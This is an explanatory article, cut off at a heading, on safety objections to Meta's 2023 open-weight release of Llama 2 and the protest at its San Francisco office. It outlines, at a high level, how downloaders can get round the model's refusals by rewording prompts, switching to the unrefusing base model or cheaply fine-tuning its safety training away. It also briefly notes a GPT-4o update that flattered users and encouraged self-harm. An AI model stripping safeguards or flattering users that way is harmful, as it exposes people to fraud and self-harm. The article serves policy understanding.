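# Safety objections to Meta's release of Llama 2 and the 2023 protest in San Francisco

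## Llama 2 and what it means to publish a model's weights

Llama 2 is a family of large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Meta, which owns Facebook, released it on 18 July 2023 and published the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it, without asking Meta and without Meta knowing. OpenAI and Google kept their models closed, as Confino noted in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (2023).

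Safety researchers and campaigners objected through that summer and autumn. On 29 September, a group of them protested outside Meta's San Francisco office against what their press notice called "irreversible proliferation" (insideHPC, *Protestors to Meta AI*, 2023). Many critics thought Llama 2 itself did little harm but worried that Meta would release each stronger successor in the same way. Others, including the protest's organiser, Holly Elmore, said the model was already unsafe. Both objections are hard to judge without knowing what people got when they downloaded it.

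### What Meta put in the download

Meta released Llama 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. (A parameter is one of the model's learned numbers, and here it means the same thing as a weight.) Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back. Touvron, Martin and colleagues explained in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical paper on the models, that they had not had time to red-team that version properly, meaning to have people attack it in search of harmful answers.

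Training the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, took about 1.7 million hours of chip time, or nearly two centuries on a single chip. Anyone who downloads the weights can use the model without repeating that training. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, it scored 68.9%, about level with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at 70.0% and well short of GPT-4 at 86.4%. It was much weaker than either at writing code.

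Each size came in two versions. The first is the base model, which Meta trained to predict the next fragment of text, using about two trillion fragments from publicly available sources. A base model is not trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests. Meta chose not to filter toxic material out of the training text, partly so that the model could be used for tasks such as detecting hate speech. Touvron and colleagues warned developers to deploy it only after doing significant safety tuning of their own.

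The second version, Llama 2-Chat, is the base model after further training in following instructions and in refusing harmful ones. The refusing part goes by the name of safety fine-tuning, and Meta did it in stages:

1. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out something harmful, together with the answer a safe model ought to give. Meta trained the model on a few thousand of these pairs.
2. Annotators wrote more such prompts, compared several of the model's own answers and picked the safest. From their choices Meta built a second model that scores answers for safety, then adjusted the chat model until its answers scored higher.
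3. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of hostile prompts, collected the improved answers, and trained the model to produce them with the instruction gone.

By Meta's own measures, this worked quite well in the chat model as shipped. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful output, the share of toxic text from the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 24.6% to 0.01%. More than 350 people took part in the red-teaming, and over several rounds the number of prompts one expert could find per hour that made the 7-billion-parameter model break the rules fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

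### The licence

Meta charged nothing for Llama 2 and allowed commercial use. Under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, anyone who accepts the terms may copy, modify and redistribute the models. But a firm whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, a condition that Fortune (2023) noted at the time and that could apply only to the largest technology companies. Nobody may use Llama 2 or its output to improve a different language model. An Acceptable Use Policy also forbids many uses, including terrorism, weapons development, malware, fraud, spam and the operation of critical infrastructure.

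IEEE Spectrum's 2023 report on the protest, which survives as an extract in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*, stated that Meta released the Llama 2 weights "without any restrictions", but the licence did contain restrictions.

It is more accurate as a description of what a downloader could physically do. Downloaders promised to follow the restrictions, but nothing in the downloaded files enforces them. Someone planning a fraud has already decided to break laws that carry heavier penalties than the loss of a Llama licence. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* reports that Meta did not reply when asked how it enforced its terms, and that no public case of the company enforcing them could be found.

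### One request, sent to two models

Touvron and colleagues showed the effect of safety training by asking two versions of their chat model for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars. The early version wrote a plea from a traveller who had lost everything in a robbery. The later version refused and explained why.

When the request goes to a hosted model, it travels over the internet to the developer's computers, where the weights stay, and only text comes back. This arrangement is called API access, after the "application programming interface" through which other software sends requests. The developer knows which account sent the message and may have checked who is behind it. A filter can block the request before it reaches the model. If it gets through, the model will probably refuse, because the developer has given it safety fine-tuning too. If clever wording gets round the refusal (a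 "jailbreak"), a second filter can catch the email before it reaches the user.

If all of that fails and the scammer gets the email, the developer still has a record of the exchange. If it finds fifty such emails in its logs, it can close the account and patch the model so that the trick stops working for everyone. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it went back to the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien et al., *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

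People do get past the safeguards on hosted models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which researchers used the developer's own fine-tuning service to strip the protections from a closed model. But the developer can see such attacks and respond to them, and the attacker may then have to start again.

A scammer could also send the same request to a copy of Llama 2-Chat on their own computer. This requires no account, and no filter runs unless the scammer installs one. Meta may hold the contact details of whoever downloaded the model, but perhaps not the scammer's, since the licence lets people pass copies on. The only safeguard left from the hosted case is Meta's training of the model to refuse such requests, which at first works, so the model declines to write the email.

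The scammer can then keep trying new wordings until one works, with nobody watching, or switch to the base model, which was never trained to refuse. The scammer can also fine-tune the chat model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Several research teams did this to Llama 2-Chat, in one case for under 200 dollars of computing. If the scammer then posts the altered copy online, other people can use it without knowing how to train models.

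Meta had the most control over Llama 2 before the release, when it decided what text to train the model on, how strongly to train it to refuse harmful requests, and whether to publish the weights. Meta can still release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. It can also sue someone who uses the model for scams, but it ordinarily will not learn who that person is, because their requests never reach Meta's computers.

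Most people who downloaded Llama 2 presumably had no interest in fraud, but they had to add the missing safeguards themselves. Meta gave them sample code and a Responsible Use Guide. The think tank New America found in *Responsible Use* (2023) that the guide relied heavily on trust in developers and gave few specifics. Even careful developers can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ordinary, harmless data, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

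The two routes also overlap, because Microsoft offered Llama 2 on its Azure cloud service from the first day, with tools for filtering content, according to Meta's announcement (2023). Customers there could have some of the protections of a hosted model. But the tools ran on Microsoft's computers, and anyone who disliked them could download the weights instead.

### Why a release cannot be undone

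Anyone who has a model's weights can make unlimited exact copies of them, and deleting the developer's original does not affect copies that other people hold. This kind of copying had already happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them online in March 2023.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model named WizardLM 2, then took it down a few hours later because they had forgotten a required check for toxic output. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* that several people had downloaded the model before the takedown and that copies were soon all over the internet.

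Llama 2 had been out for ten weeks when the protesters gathered. Two days earlier, Meta's *The Llama Ecosystem* (2023) had reported more than 30 million downloads of Llama-based models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, a third of them in the previous 30 days. The count doesn't measure how many people had Llama 2, because it includes the first LLaMA and models that other people had built from the family, and one person can download many times. Still, with that many downloads and over 7,000 modified versions already published by outside developers, a recall would have been hopeless.

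Under the Llama 2 licence, Meta has no general right to recall the model, so users who keep to the terms can continue using it. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end that user's rights, and the user must then delete the model.

Tse and colleagues call this an asymmetry, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but cannot withdraw them once they are out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also treat open releases as irreversible in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that grew out of an intergovernmental summit. The word "irreversible" in the protesters' slogan is therefore accurate. Most of the argument is instead about whether the copies do any harm.

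### "Open-weight" and "open source"

Meta called Llama 2 open source, and so did much of the press. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected at once. An open-source licence may not discriminate against groups of users or fields of use. The Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* pointed out that Llama 2's licence discriminates against both, through its special terms for very large companies and its list of forbidden purposes.

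The licence is only one problem with calling Llama 2 open source. A programmer can read, understand and correct source code, but cannot do the same with the seventy billion numbers that make up the model's weights. Meta also did not publish the training data, from which somebody might reconstruct how those numbers came about. The same is true of most models that people call open source, which is why Tse and colleagues prefer "open-weight" for any model whose weights the public can download.

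That is also the better word for an argument about safety, because the scammer's options depend on having the weights. They would be much the same if the licence were stricter or if Meta had also published its training data.

### Who the critics were

The "safety community" in this dispute means researchers and advocates who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some fear misuse, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic. Some fear loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. They worked in universities, charities, campaign groups and AI companies. The community has no formal membership or agreed position, and its members disagreed about whether Llama 2 was dangerous, whether later models would be, and whether a street protest was a sensible way to object.

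Safety researchers did not all oppose open weights. Casper and colleagues, who include several well-known safety researchers, explain why the risks of publishing weights are so hard to manage, but in the same paper they count independent safety research among the main benefits.

The main dates of 2023 are these:

- **18 July:** Meta releases Llama 2.
- **25 July:** A subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee holds a hearing on AI regulation.
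- **13 September:** Senators meet technology executives and critics at a closed forum on AI in Washington.
- **29 September:** Protesters gather outside Meta's building at 250 Howard Street, San Francisco.
- **October:** Researchers publish the first studies of Llama 2 with its safety training removed.
- **1–2 November:** Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.

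## The protest outside Meta's San Francisco office

This was the first protest Holly Elmore had run. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and had worked at the think tank Rethink Priorities. She had heard about the risks of AI for about ten years through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, but she had not worked on the problem.

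That changed in April 2023, Elmore recalled in *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an early 2024 interview with The Inside View. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had just published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the polls that followed showed wide public support for regulating AI. People in AI safety had long assumed that the public would not understand the issue, and Elmore took the polls as proof that this assumption was out of date.

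She looked for a campaign to join, found nobody else in the San Francisco Bay Area willing to do public advocacy, and started organising. In a published conversation with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, she said she chose a protest because passers-by understand at once that somebody finds something unacceptable, which a blog post weighing pros and cons often fails to get across (Elmore, Miles and jacobjacob, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*).

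### The announcement

Elmore (2023) posted the invitation, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, on 19 September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI. She asked readers to come to 250 Howard Street at 4pm on Friday 29 September. They could sign up on Facebook, which Meta owns, and Elmore wrote in a footnote that she liked the irony.

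In three sentences, the invitation made both of the objections that critics were raising that year. It said that Meta's most advanced models were "fundamentally unsafe", because anyone who has the weights can remove the safety measures, and that later models would have more dangerous capabilities. It did not say which objection mattered more, but it called on Meta to change its policy before releasing those later models.

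It then made three demands of Meta:

- Stop the "irreversible proliferation" of model weights.
- Take AI risks seriously.
- Take responsibility for the harms its AIs cause.

An outsider could check only whether Meta had met the first demand. Meta could have answered the second by pointing to the 350 people who had red-teamed Llama 2, and the invitation did not specify what taking responsibility would involve. Elmore had also accused Meta of taking advantage of the goodwill toward open-source software, but she dropped that accusation before the protest because it confused people.

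Elmore planned a friendly protest, with a sign-making party beforehand and drinks afterwards, and would lead a group over from Berkeley. When a reader asked whether any AI researchers worked in the building, Elmore did not say, but she described the protest as peaceful and conversational and said she had picked the hour so that protesters could talk to employees leaving work. Another reader, Steven Byrnes, had doubts about this plan. When protesters once gathered outside a firm where he worked, management emailed the staff to suggest using a side door, and he did.

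Some people who said they would attend did not share Elmore's view of Llama 2. Matthew Barnett wrote under the announcement that the Llama models were not dangerous yet, and was "vaguely against" trying to stop AI development at that point. Barnett still planned to go, arguing that safe original weights do not guarantee a safe model and that terrorists would eventually be able to use Meta's models if the company kept publishing them. A grantmaker who posts as Linch was unsure whether the protest would do more good than harm. Linch planned to go partly because some of the money behind effective altruism probably came indirectly from Meta, and attending was a way to counter the resulting bias.

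### The press notice

The organisers' press notice, which insideHPC ran in full, explains the choice of target better than the invitation does. In it, Elmore said that Meta, unlike the other leading AI companies, planned to keep publishing its models' weights. If one of those models turned out to be unsafe, nobody could recall it.

The notice listed the safeguards that are lost when people download a model instead of using it through an API, and added that Meta had also published a base model with no safety fine-tuning. The invitation had not mentioned the base model, which Elmore did not know about until a reader on LessWrong brought it up.

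The notice then argued that the safety of a language model depends on more than whether it says hateful things, since developers were increasingly building these models into agents that act without a person approving each step. It said researchers had found that language models could help with phishing campaigns, cyberattacks, dangerous chemicals and the planning of biological attacks, and that the models would get better at all of this. These findings were about language models in general, and the notice did not say which of them applied to Llama 2, so a reporter reading quickly could easily have assumed that they all did. Peter Park, a researcher at MIT, addressed Llama 2 more directly in a statement predicting that it and its successors would make fraud and propaganda easier.

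Elmore also criticized Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. She said he was not worried about bad actors getting powerful AI, even AI at or above human level, and she objected to a "Wild West where my good AI fights your bad AI". Elsewhere, the notice attributed this trust in "good guy AIs" to Meta as a whole, although LeCun is the only person it names as holding a similar view.

Elmore's alternative was to regulate AI the way governments regulate pharmaceuticals and aircraft, "so that it is safe before it is released". A drug company has to show a regulator that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and an aircraft maker has to do the same before its plane can carry airline passengers. The public doesn't have to show that either product is dangerous. Elmore told Miles that she wanted this for AI in general.

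The comparison suits published weights quite well. Regulators can pull a drug from pharmacies or ground a fleet of aircraft, but nobody can recall published weights, so any check has to come before release.

But the comparison with drug approval also supports more than the protesters asked for. A rule modelled on drug approval would cover OpenAI's and Google's hosted models too, which had not passed an official safety test either. A government would have to impose the rule, whereas the protesters addressed all three demands to Meta.

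### What happened on the day

The Inside View's interviewer remembered about ten people handing out flyers. Elmore corrected this to 25, but there is no independent count. Before the event, she wrote that even a turnout of 12 or fewer would be a success if the organisers learned from it and the press noticed. Wired and the Guardian had already covered protests of fewer than ten people by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI.

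One banner read "Don't open source doomsday", the news site DailyAI reported the following week. The protesters had also set up a website that quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, playing down the dangers of open releases.

Miles brought a sign reading "Careful Now". He told Elmore he wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign, and that he was not really the sort of person who goes to protests.

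Elmore had chosen the 4pm start to allow conversations with Meta employees, but neither her later accounts nor DailyAI's report mentions one, or any response from the company. Her accounts are mostly about journalists and people online.

People online were often hostile. Elmore thought her request that Meta not share its model weights was very simple, but some readers disliked the activist tone and others found it too technical. Someone on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly believing that foreign companies could not build models as powerful as Meta's. She did not think this reading was in good faith, but she concluded that people in a heated argument will use any opening to misunderstand. She called the open-source machine learning community "pretty nasty" (Elmore and colleagues).

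### Coverage and cost

The protest drew only 25 people, but IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large professional body for engineers, covered it in early October. This was the most prominent article about the protest. Its opening, which beSpacific reprinted, presents the protest as one side of a wider dispute over open AI. It gives the protesters' charge of irreversible proliferation, then the opposing view that openness is the only way to ensure trust in the technology.

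DailyAI's position was less clear. It compared Meta's releases to throwing "a live grenade" into the public sphere, but ended by doubting that leaving AI to a select few would be any better. It quoted the invitation's description of Meta's models as "fundamentally unsafe", but didn't indicate that safety researchers disagreed about this. It also quoted Elmore saying that the policy of releasing weights would become more dangerous as the models became more powerful, which is a different claim and easier to defend.

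Elmore told The Inside View that the press interest was far greater than she had expected and that she could barely keep up with it. She suspected that many of the journalists already had things they wanted to say about Meta and that the protest gave them an occasion; she didn't attribute their interest to the strength of her argument. Some asked her about other ways the company had annoyed people. She also thought it helped that the story was new and simple, with people outside a company's building who wanted the company to stop doing something. She described the protest, a little uncertainly, as the first AI safety protest in the United States, or at least the first at Meta.

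That explanation seems right, and it means the coverage is weak evidence that the public understood the point about weights, because a reporter can report on a dispute with Meta without explaining what a model weight is.

Elmore estimated that the Meta protest cost around $2,000, excluding her own salary, and gave the same figure for the protest she ran in October. She considered both pretty successful at that price. Someone who attended the October protest objected that most of the cost fell on the people who turned up, and thought the true figure for that event was above $10,000 if their time was valued at $100 an hour or more. At $100 an hour, if the 25 people at Meta each gave up three hours, their time was worth $7,500, several times what Elmore spent, though they may not have otherwise used the afternoon as well.

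### The October protest

Three weeks later, on Saturday 21 October, PauseAI and its allies held protests in several countries. The two events are easy to confuse because Elmore also organised the San Francisco part of the October protests, and some of the same people probably came. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an advocacy group, listed the events separately in its newsletter that autumn, but it wrongly placed the September protest at Meta's headquarters, which are in Menlo Park.

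In the October protests, PauseAI instead demanded that governments stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It timed the protests for the run-up to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It asked the politicians attending to put safety ahead of economic growth, and asked AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. PauseAI addressed model weights only indirectly, by saying that regulation should apply before a company starts training a model because it is very hard to control how a new capability spreads once it exists.

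The organisers of the October event advertised seven locations in six countries. In San Francisco, protesters in orange shirts met in a park. One of them estimated that 30 to 40 people came and that 2,000 to 3,000 people walked or drove past in two hours. The same protester already knew about 80% of those who came from the local AI safety and effective altruism scene. These estimates don't cover the turnout at Meta.

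Elmore told The Inside View that journalists paid less attention this time, though she wasn't sure why. The novelty had gone, and people in a park who want a summit abroad to go well are a less obvious story than people outside an office. She still moved away from the subject of model weights. In late September she had written that irreversible proliferation was harder to explain than she had expected, even to knowledgeable people, and that her next several events would probably stick to the simpler message of a pause.

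The September protest seems to have been the only one at Meta in 2023 about model weights. Protesters also gathered at the Menlo Park headquarters on 3 November, but a photograph published by Human Rights Watch shows that they were objecting to what they saw as Meta's censorship of posts about Palestine. Elmore next planned a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco office for 12 February 2024, over the company's work with the Pentagon.

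## The argument that Llama 2 set a precedent for more dangerous models

Matthew Barnett thought Meta's models were not yet dangerous, but he signed up for a protest against the company because he objected to the direction of its releases. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, urged the organisers to make that their main objection.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had made the same objection two months earlier. Anthropic sells access to its models but keeps their weights private. On 25 July 2023, a week after Meta released Llama 2, Amodei testified at a Senate hearing with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. When the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, brought up open models, including Meta's, Amodei replied that the risks of those released so far were "relatively limited", according to the transcript in the Senate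 Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He wasn't sure he objected to those models on their own, but he thought companies were going down "a very dangerous path" by releasing larger and larger ones.

Pieced together from what several critics said that year, the full argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after a release.
2. Safeguards do not bind someone who holds the weights.
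3. Later models will be more capable, including at things that could kill many people.
4. Meta will go on publishing its models' weights.
5. So Meta should change its policy before it has a dangerous model, because afterwards will be too late.

### The case for each step

A release is permanent because people can copy the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, adds a reason why later fixes won't help much either. A browser security patch leaves users better off, but a safety update to a language model often makes it refuse things the old version would do. Users who want those things have a reason to keep the old version, and people planning harm have the strongest reason.

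Permanence also defeats one of the main remedies proposed at the hearing. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) proposed basic safety requirements and said that systems that broke them should be removed from the market. He expected this threat to make companies work harder to understand what they were selling. A regulator could enforce removal of a hosted model by ordering the developer to switch it off, but an order to Meta would not remove other people's copies of a published model.

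Seger and colleagues wrote that developers had no reliable way to stop people from removing safeguards. The teams that undid Llama 2-Chat's safety training in October 2023 confirmed this. Seger and colleagues also wrote that anyone with a model's weights can train new abilities into it. A developer may therefore test a model thoroughly, find it safe, and still learn little about the versions that people will make from it.

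Amodei was a little less absolute. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there might be ways to release a model openly while making its guardrails harder to get around, though he called this a much harder problem. He wanted the senators to challenge supporters of open release to solve it. If those supporters succeeded, much of the argument would no longer hold, since a powerful model that reliably refused to help with weapons would be far less worrying to publish.

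The claim that later models will be much more capable rests partly on estimates of how fast the inputs to training are growing. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) estimated the power of an AI system from the number of chips used in training, their speed and the efficiency of the training methods. He said that the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was roughly doubling every year. Multiplied together, these rates imply growth of about six to twenty times a year, or at least thirtyfold in two years. However, a thirtyfold increase in inputs doesn't make a model thirty times better at any particular task.

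Amodei based his view of the danger on a six-month study that Anthropic conducted with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The study found that the AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from this that there was a substantial risk that systems would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026.

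In his written forecast, he said the risk would arise if developers did not put appropriate guardrails in place, but he left out that condition when he read his opening statement aloud. The condition matters a great deal for open weights because whoever downloads them decides whether the guardrails stay. A company that hosts an equally capable model can try to keep its guardrails on, as Anthropic said it was doing with its own models.

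The forecast was about frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and Llama 2 wasn't one of them. An open model would presumably become dangerous some time after the best closed models did. But Seger and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this delay, because a model does not become harmless when a better one appears.

Outsiders could do little to check the biology study, because Amodei described it to the senators only in broad terms and offered private briefings for more. He also had a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with anyone who gives models away. But he wanted Anthropic's models to face the same compulsory safety tests as everyone else's, and he accepted that the tests might slow AI development substantially. Bengio and Russell had no comparable business to protect, and both told the senators that progress was very fast. In *Written Testimony of Professor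 Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio said he had previously expected human-level AI to take anywhere from a few decades to a century, but now thought it could take between a few years and a couple of decades.

The critics had weaker evidence that Meta would keep publishing its weights. The organisers' press notice stated this as Meta's plan, and the invitation assumed it. Barnett, commenting under Elmore's announcement, wrote more cautiously, "if Meta continues". Neither he nor the invitation quoted a promise from the company. They were extrapolating from its behaviour, which was reasonable in 2023, because Meta had responded to the leak of the first LLaMA by offering the next model to nearly everyone.

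Amodei and Bengio both argued for acting before a dangerous model existed. Amodei said governments should write policy for the technology they will face in two or three years. Bengio thought governments could not wait for a crisis, and he cited the COVID pandemic as an example of how quickly events can catch people off guard. At the hearing, he recommended to the Senate Judiciary Committee, as an immediate step, that no more large pretrained models be released. Only a handful of companies could afford to train one, so a government would have few firms to deal with.

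Bengio's position was also about present risks. He made that suggestion in answer to a question about elections, after explaining that someone could cheaply retrain a public model to behave like an internet troll, which he thought was already possible.

### What Meta could do instead

Seger and colleagues think that open release has done more good than harm for most software and AI so far, and they do not want companies to keep everything closed. They say they are not calling existing models too risky, and they make no prediction about the next generation, though they consider it prudent to plan as if it could be dangerous. They advise developers to work out why they want to publish a model and then look for a safer way to get the same benefit.

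One alternative is staged release, in which the developer offers a small version through an API, watches how people use and misuse it, and then moves on to a larger one. If the developer has to add many safeguards along the way, publishing the weights would probably go badly, because downloaders could remove all of them. It can publish with more confidence if few were needed. Staged release makes people who would have benefited from the model wait, and competitors may take the developer's customers in the meantime.

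Developers can also let outsiders look for problems before a release. The testers should be able to fine-tune the model, since people who download it will be able to. At the time, developers chose their own auditors, and Seger and colleagues worried that developers would pick friendly ones. Developers can pay members of the public to report problems, too. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 worth of prizes, but few of the problems were new to it.

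Some safety researchers study a model's internal workings, which requires full or nearly full access to the weights. A developer could send the weights only to people it has vetted, record who they are, and put a distinct fingerprint on each copy so that it can trace a leak. Meta tried a version of this with the first LLaMA, and someone leaked the weights about a week later.

A special API for researchers would avoid the leak by keeping the model on the developer's computers while giving them deeper access to it, but nobody had fully built one in 2023. Seger and colleagues also suggest that an independent body should decide who gets access, because a company might otherwise favour researchers whose work suits it.

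Bengio proposed a stricter system that would require a licence for access to trained models above a certain level of ability. He compared this to flying passenger jets, which society allows only a few trustworthy and skilled people to do. He saw that licensing could concentrate power in a few companies, so he wanted many of the licence holders to be obliged to spread the benefits.

Meta could have adopted most of these ideas and still published Llama 2. The model might well have passed under staged release, and Bengio would require licences only for models above his threshold. The protesters, however, called on Meta to stop publishing weights, with no exception for weak models. Someone who thinks Llama 2 was harmless but a successor may not be has good reason to demand a test before each release, but less reason to demand that all releases stop.

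### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Meta releases three models, each more capable than the last, and that each brings the world 1 unit of benefit. A catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. The first release adds a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and each later release adds ten times as much as the one before. The expected harm of a release is the chance of catastrophe it adds multiplied by 1,000, and its net value is its benefit minus that expected harm.

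| Release | Benefit | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0.01 | 10 | −9 |

Someone who judges each release separately will approve the first, be indifferent to the second and reject the third. If they had to accept or reject all three together, they would reject them, because the three values add up to −8.1. They can therefore be glad that Meta published the first model and still oppose its policy of publishing every model.

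Barnett reasoned similarly. In the comments on Elmore's post, he wrote that a single bioterrorist attack would probably reverse all the good that Meta's open releases had done. The catastrophe in the example is big enough to do that hundreds of times over.

The result depends on the danger growing faster than the benefit. More capable models are also more useful. If the benefit grew tenfold each time too, the net values would be 0.9, 9 and 90, and Meta should publish all three models. The critics need a reason to think the danger will grow faster, and Amodei's account of biological weapons provides one. A model that can explain nine of ten difficult steps is not much use to someone who can't do the tenth, so the danger could rise sharply once a model can explain them all. The model's usefulness to everyone else would probably rise more gradually.

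If the chance of catastrophe only doubled with each release, and the benefit stayed at 1, the first four releases would be worth making and the fifth would do net harm. This slower increase would give Meta and governments longer to prepare, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

The example also shows when it makes sense to oppose the first release itself. If that release has no effect on whether Meta publishes the third model, its value is still 0.9, and critics should save their objections for the third. If it makes the third release more likely, each added percentage point of likelihood subtracts 0.09 from that value, so an increase of ten points cancels the whole benefit. Anyone who says that publishing Llama 2 was a mistake because of the precedent is claiming an effect of this kind.

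### How a harmless release could lead to a dangerous one

Meta might have committed itself to publishing later models by releasing Llama 2. It had no legal duty to do so, since the Llama 2 licence covers only Llama 2, but a company's reputation and the people it hires can also constrain it. Seger and colleagues note that outside developers who work with a company's open models become a natural pool of recruits, already familiar with its tools. Some of those recruits might object or leave if the company stopped publishing. This seems a plausible source of pressure, but a company can disappoint its staff and admirers if it has a good enough reason.

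Meta might also have set a norm for other developers, because a rival that wanted to publish a risky model could point to Meta and say that this was normal practice. But other developers were already publishing large models before Llama 2. Seger and colleagues list eight other organisations that had recently chosen to do so, including Stability AI and EleutherAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had moved towards tighter control. Meta had far more money than most of those eight and could have strengthened the existing norm, but it is hard to say how much difference a single release made.

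Finally, each release may create more people who would resist an end to later releases. Outside developers had already built thousands of models on Llama by the time of the protest. A startup that has built its product on Llama 2 can keep using it whatever Meta does next, but it will count on a better version and may lobby against any law that would prevent one. The hostility protesters met online suggests that open release already had committed defenders, but people liked open-source software long before Llama 2, so the release can't explain much of that support.

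Barnett, the Senate witnesses, and Seger and colleagues objected to a policy that they expected Meta to continue. Amodei's words to the Senate Judiciary Committee were "if the path continues". They never argued that releasing Llama 2 would oblige Meta to release something worse, that rivals would copy it, or that its users would block a change of course. "Precedent" is therefore a slightly misleading name for their objection, because they objected to a trend, whether or not Llama 2 had caused any of it.

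This makes the objection easier to defend, since nobody has to measure how much one release influences the next. It also weakens the objection as a criticism of Llama 2. If the release didn't make a more dangerous one more likely, it may have been a good decision by the critics' own estimate of the risks.

### Whether Meta could be relied on to stop

Meta could reply that it would publish models while they were harmless and stop when they became dangerous. In the worked example, a company that did this would gain the 0.9 and never make the third release. Stopping is easy, because a company only has to keep the files on its own computers. Meta had already shown some restraint by holding back one size of Llama 2. The critics need a reason to doubt that it would do the same when far more was at stake.

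The best reason to worry about the precedent is that Meta might not recognize when a model is too dangerous to release. Seger and colleagues point out that new abilities have often appeared in models unexpectedly, and that developers have sometimes discovered them only after release. Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it was hard to find everything bad a system could do without giving it to a large number of users. He expected developers to test a system, think it safe and turn out to be wrong, at least once and perhaps repeatedly.

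A company that publishes weights would then learn of its mistake too late, even if it were neither greedy nor reckless. It could try to stop well short of the point where it expects danger, but it would have to give up some useful and probably harmless releases, and it would need a fairly good idea of where the danger begins.

Companies may also disagree with their critics about what counts as dangerous. A few days before the hearing, seven leading AI companies, including Meta, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Bengio told the senators that these companies probably all had different ideas of what a dangerous system was, and he wanted the government to define the term and keep the definition current. Meta's Yann LeCun was much less worried about misuse than the witnesses were. If his view prevailed inside the company, Meta could sincerely intend to withhold dangerous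 models and still publish ones that Bengio would have held back.

Companies also have a financial incentive to release open models. Outside developers improve the models for free, and Seger and colleagues explain that the original developer can easily build those improvements into its own products. Openness is good for a company's image, too. Blumenthal, who had joined Senator Josh Hawley in writing to Meta about the first LLaMA, suspected that business decisions were driving the company's releases.

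But commercial interest could just as easily lead Meta to withhold its models. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million, and cite a projection that it would rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion. Shareholders may tolerate giving away a model that cost $50 million but object to giving away one that cost $5 billion. Meta might then stop publishing for reasons unrelated to safety, and only its later releases could show which consideration weighed more.

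Such doubts led Seger and colleagues to conclude that governments would probably have to get involved, since developers might not properly assess the risks or act on their findings on their own. One option, which Russell favoured, is to make developers liable for harm they could have foreseen. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, a label advising against keeping too much in one place would not excuse the company. Meta's Acceptable Use Policy is similar to that label, although in Amodei's view the models released with it in 2023 were not yet comparably dangerous.

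The threat of a lawsuit may make a company more careful, but a court can act only after harm has occurred and may struggle to trace an attack to a particular model. Seger and colleagues therefore regard regulation as the only way to enforce safety standards before a release. They also warn that regulation is expensive to comply with, that the industry may capture the regulator, and that companies that sell access to closed models could use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors who give theirs away.

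## The argument that Llama 2 was already dangerous

Some critics thought Llama 2 was already dangerous when Meta released it in July 2023, so their objection didn't rely on a forecast about later models. Their most striking evidence came from Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit known for campaigning against the harms of social media.

### The exchange at the Senate forum

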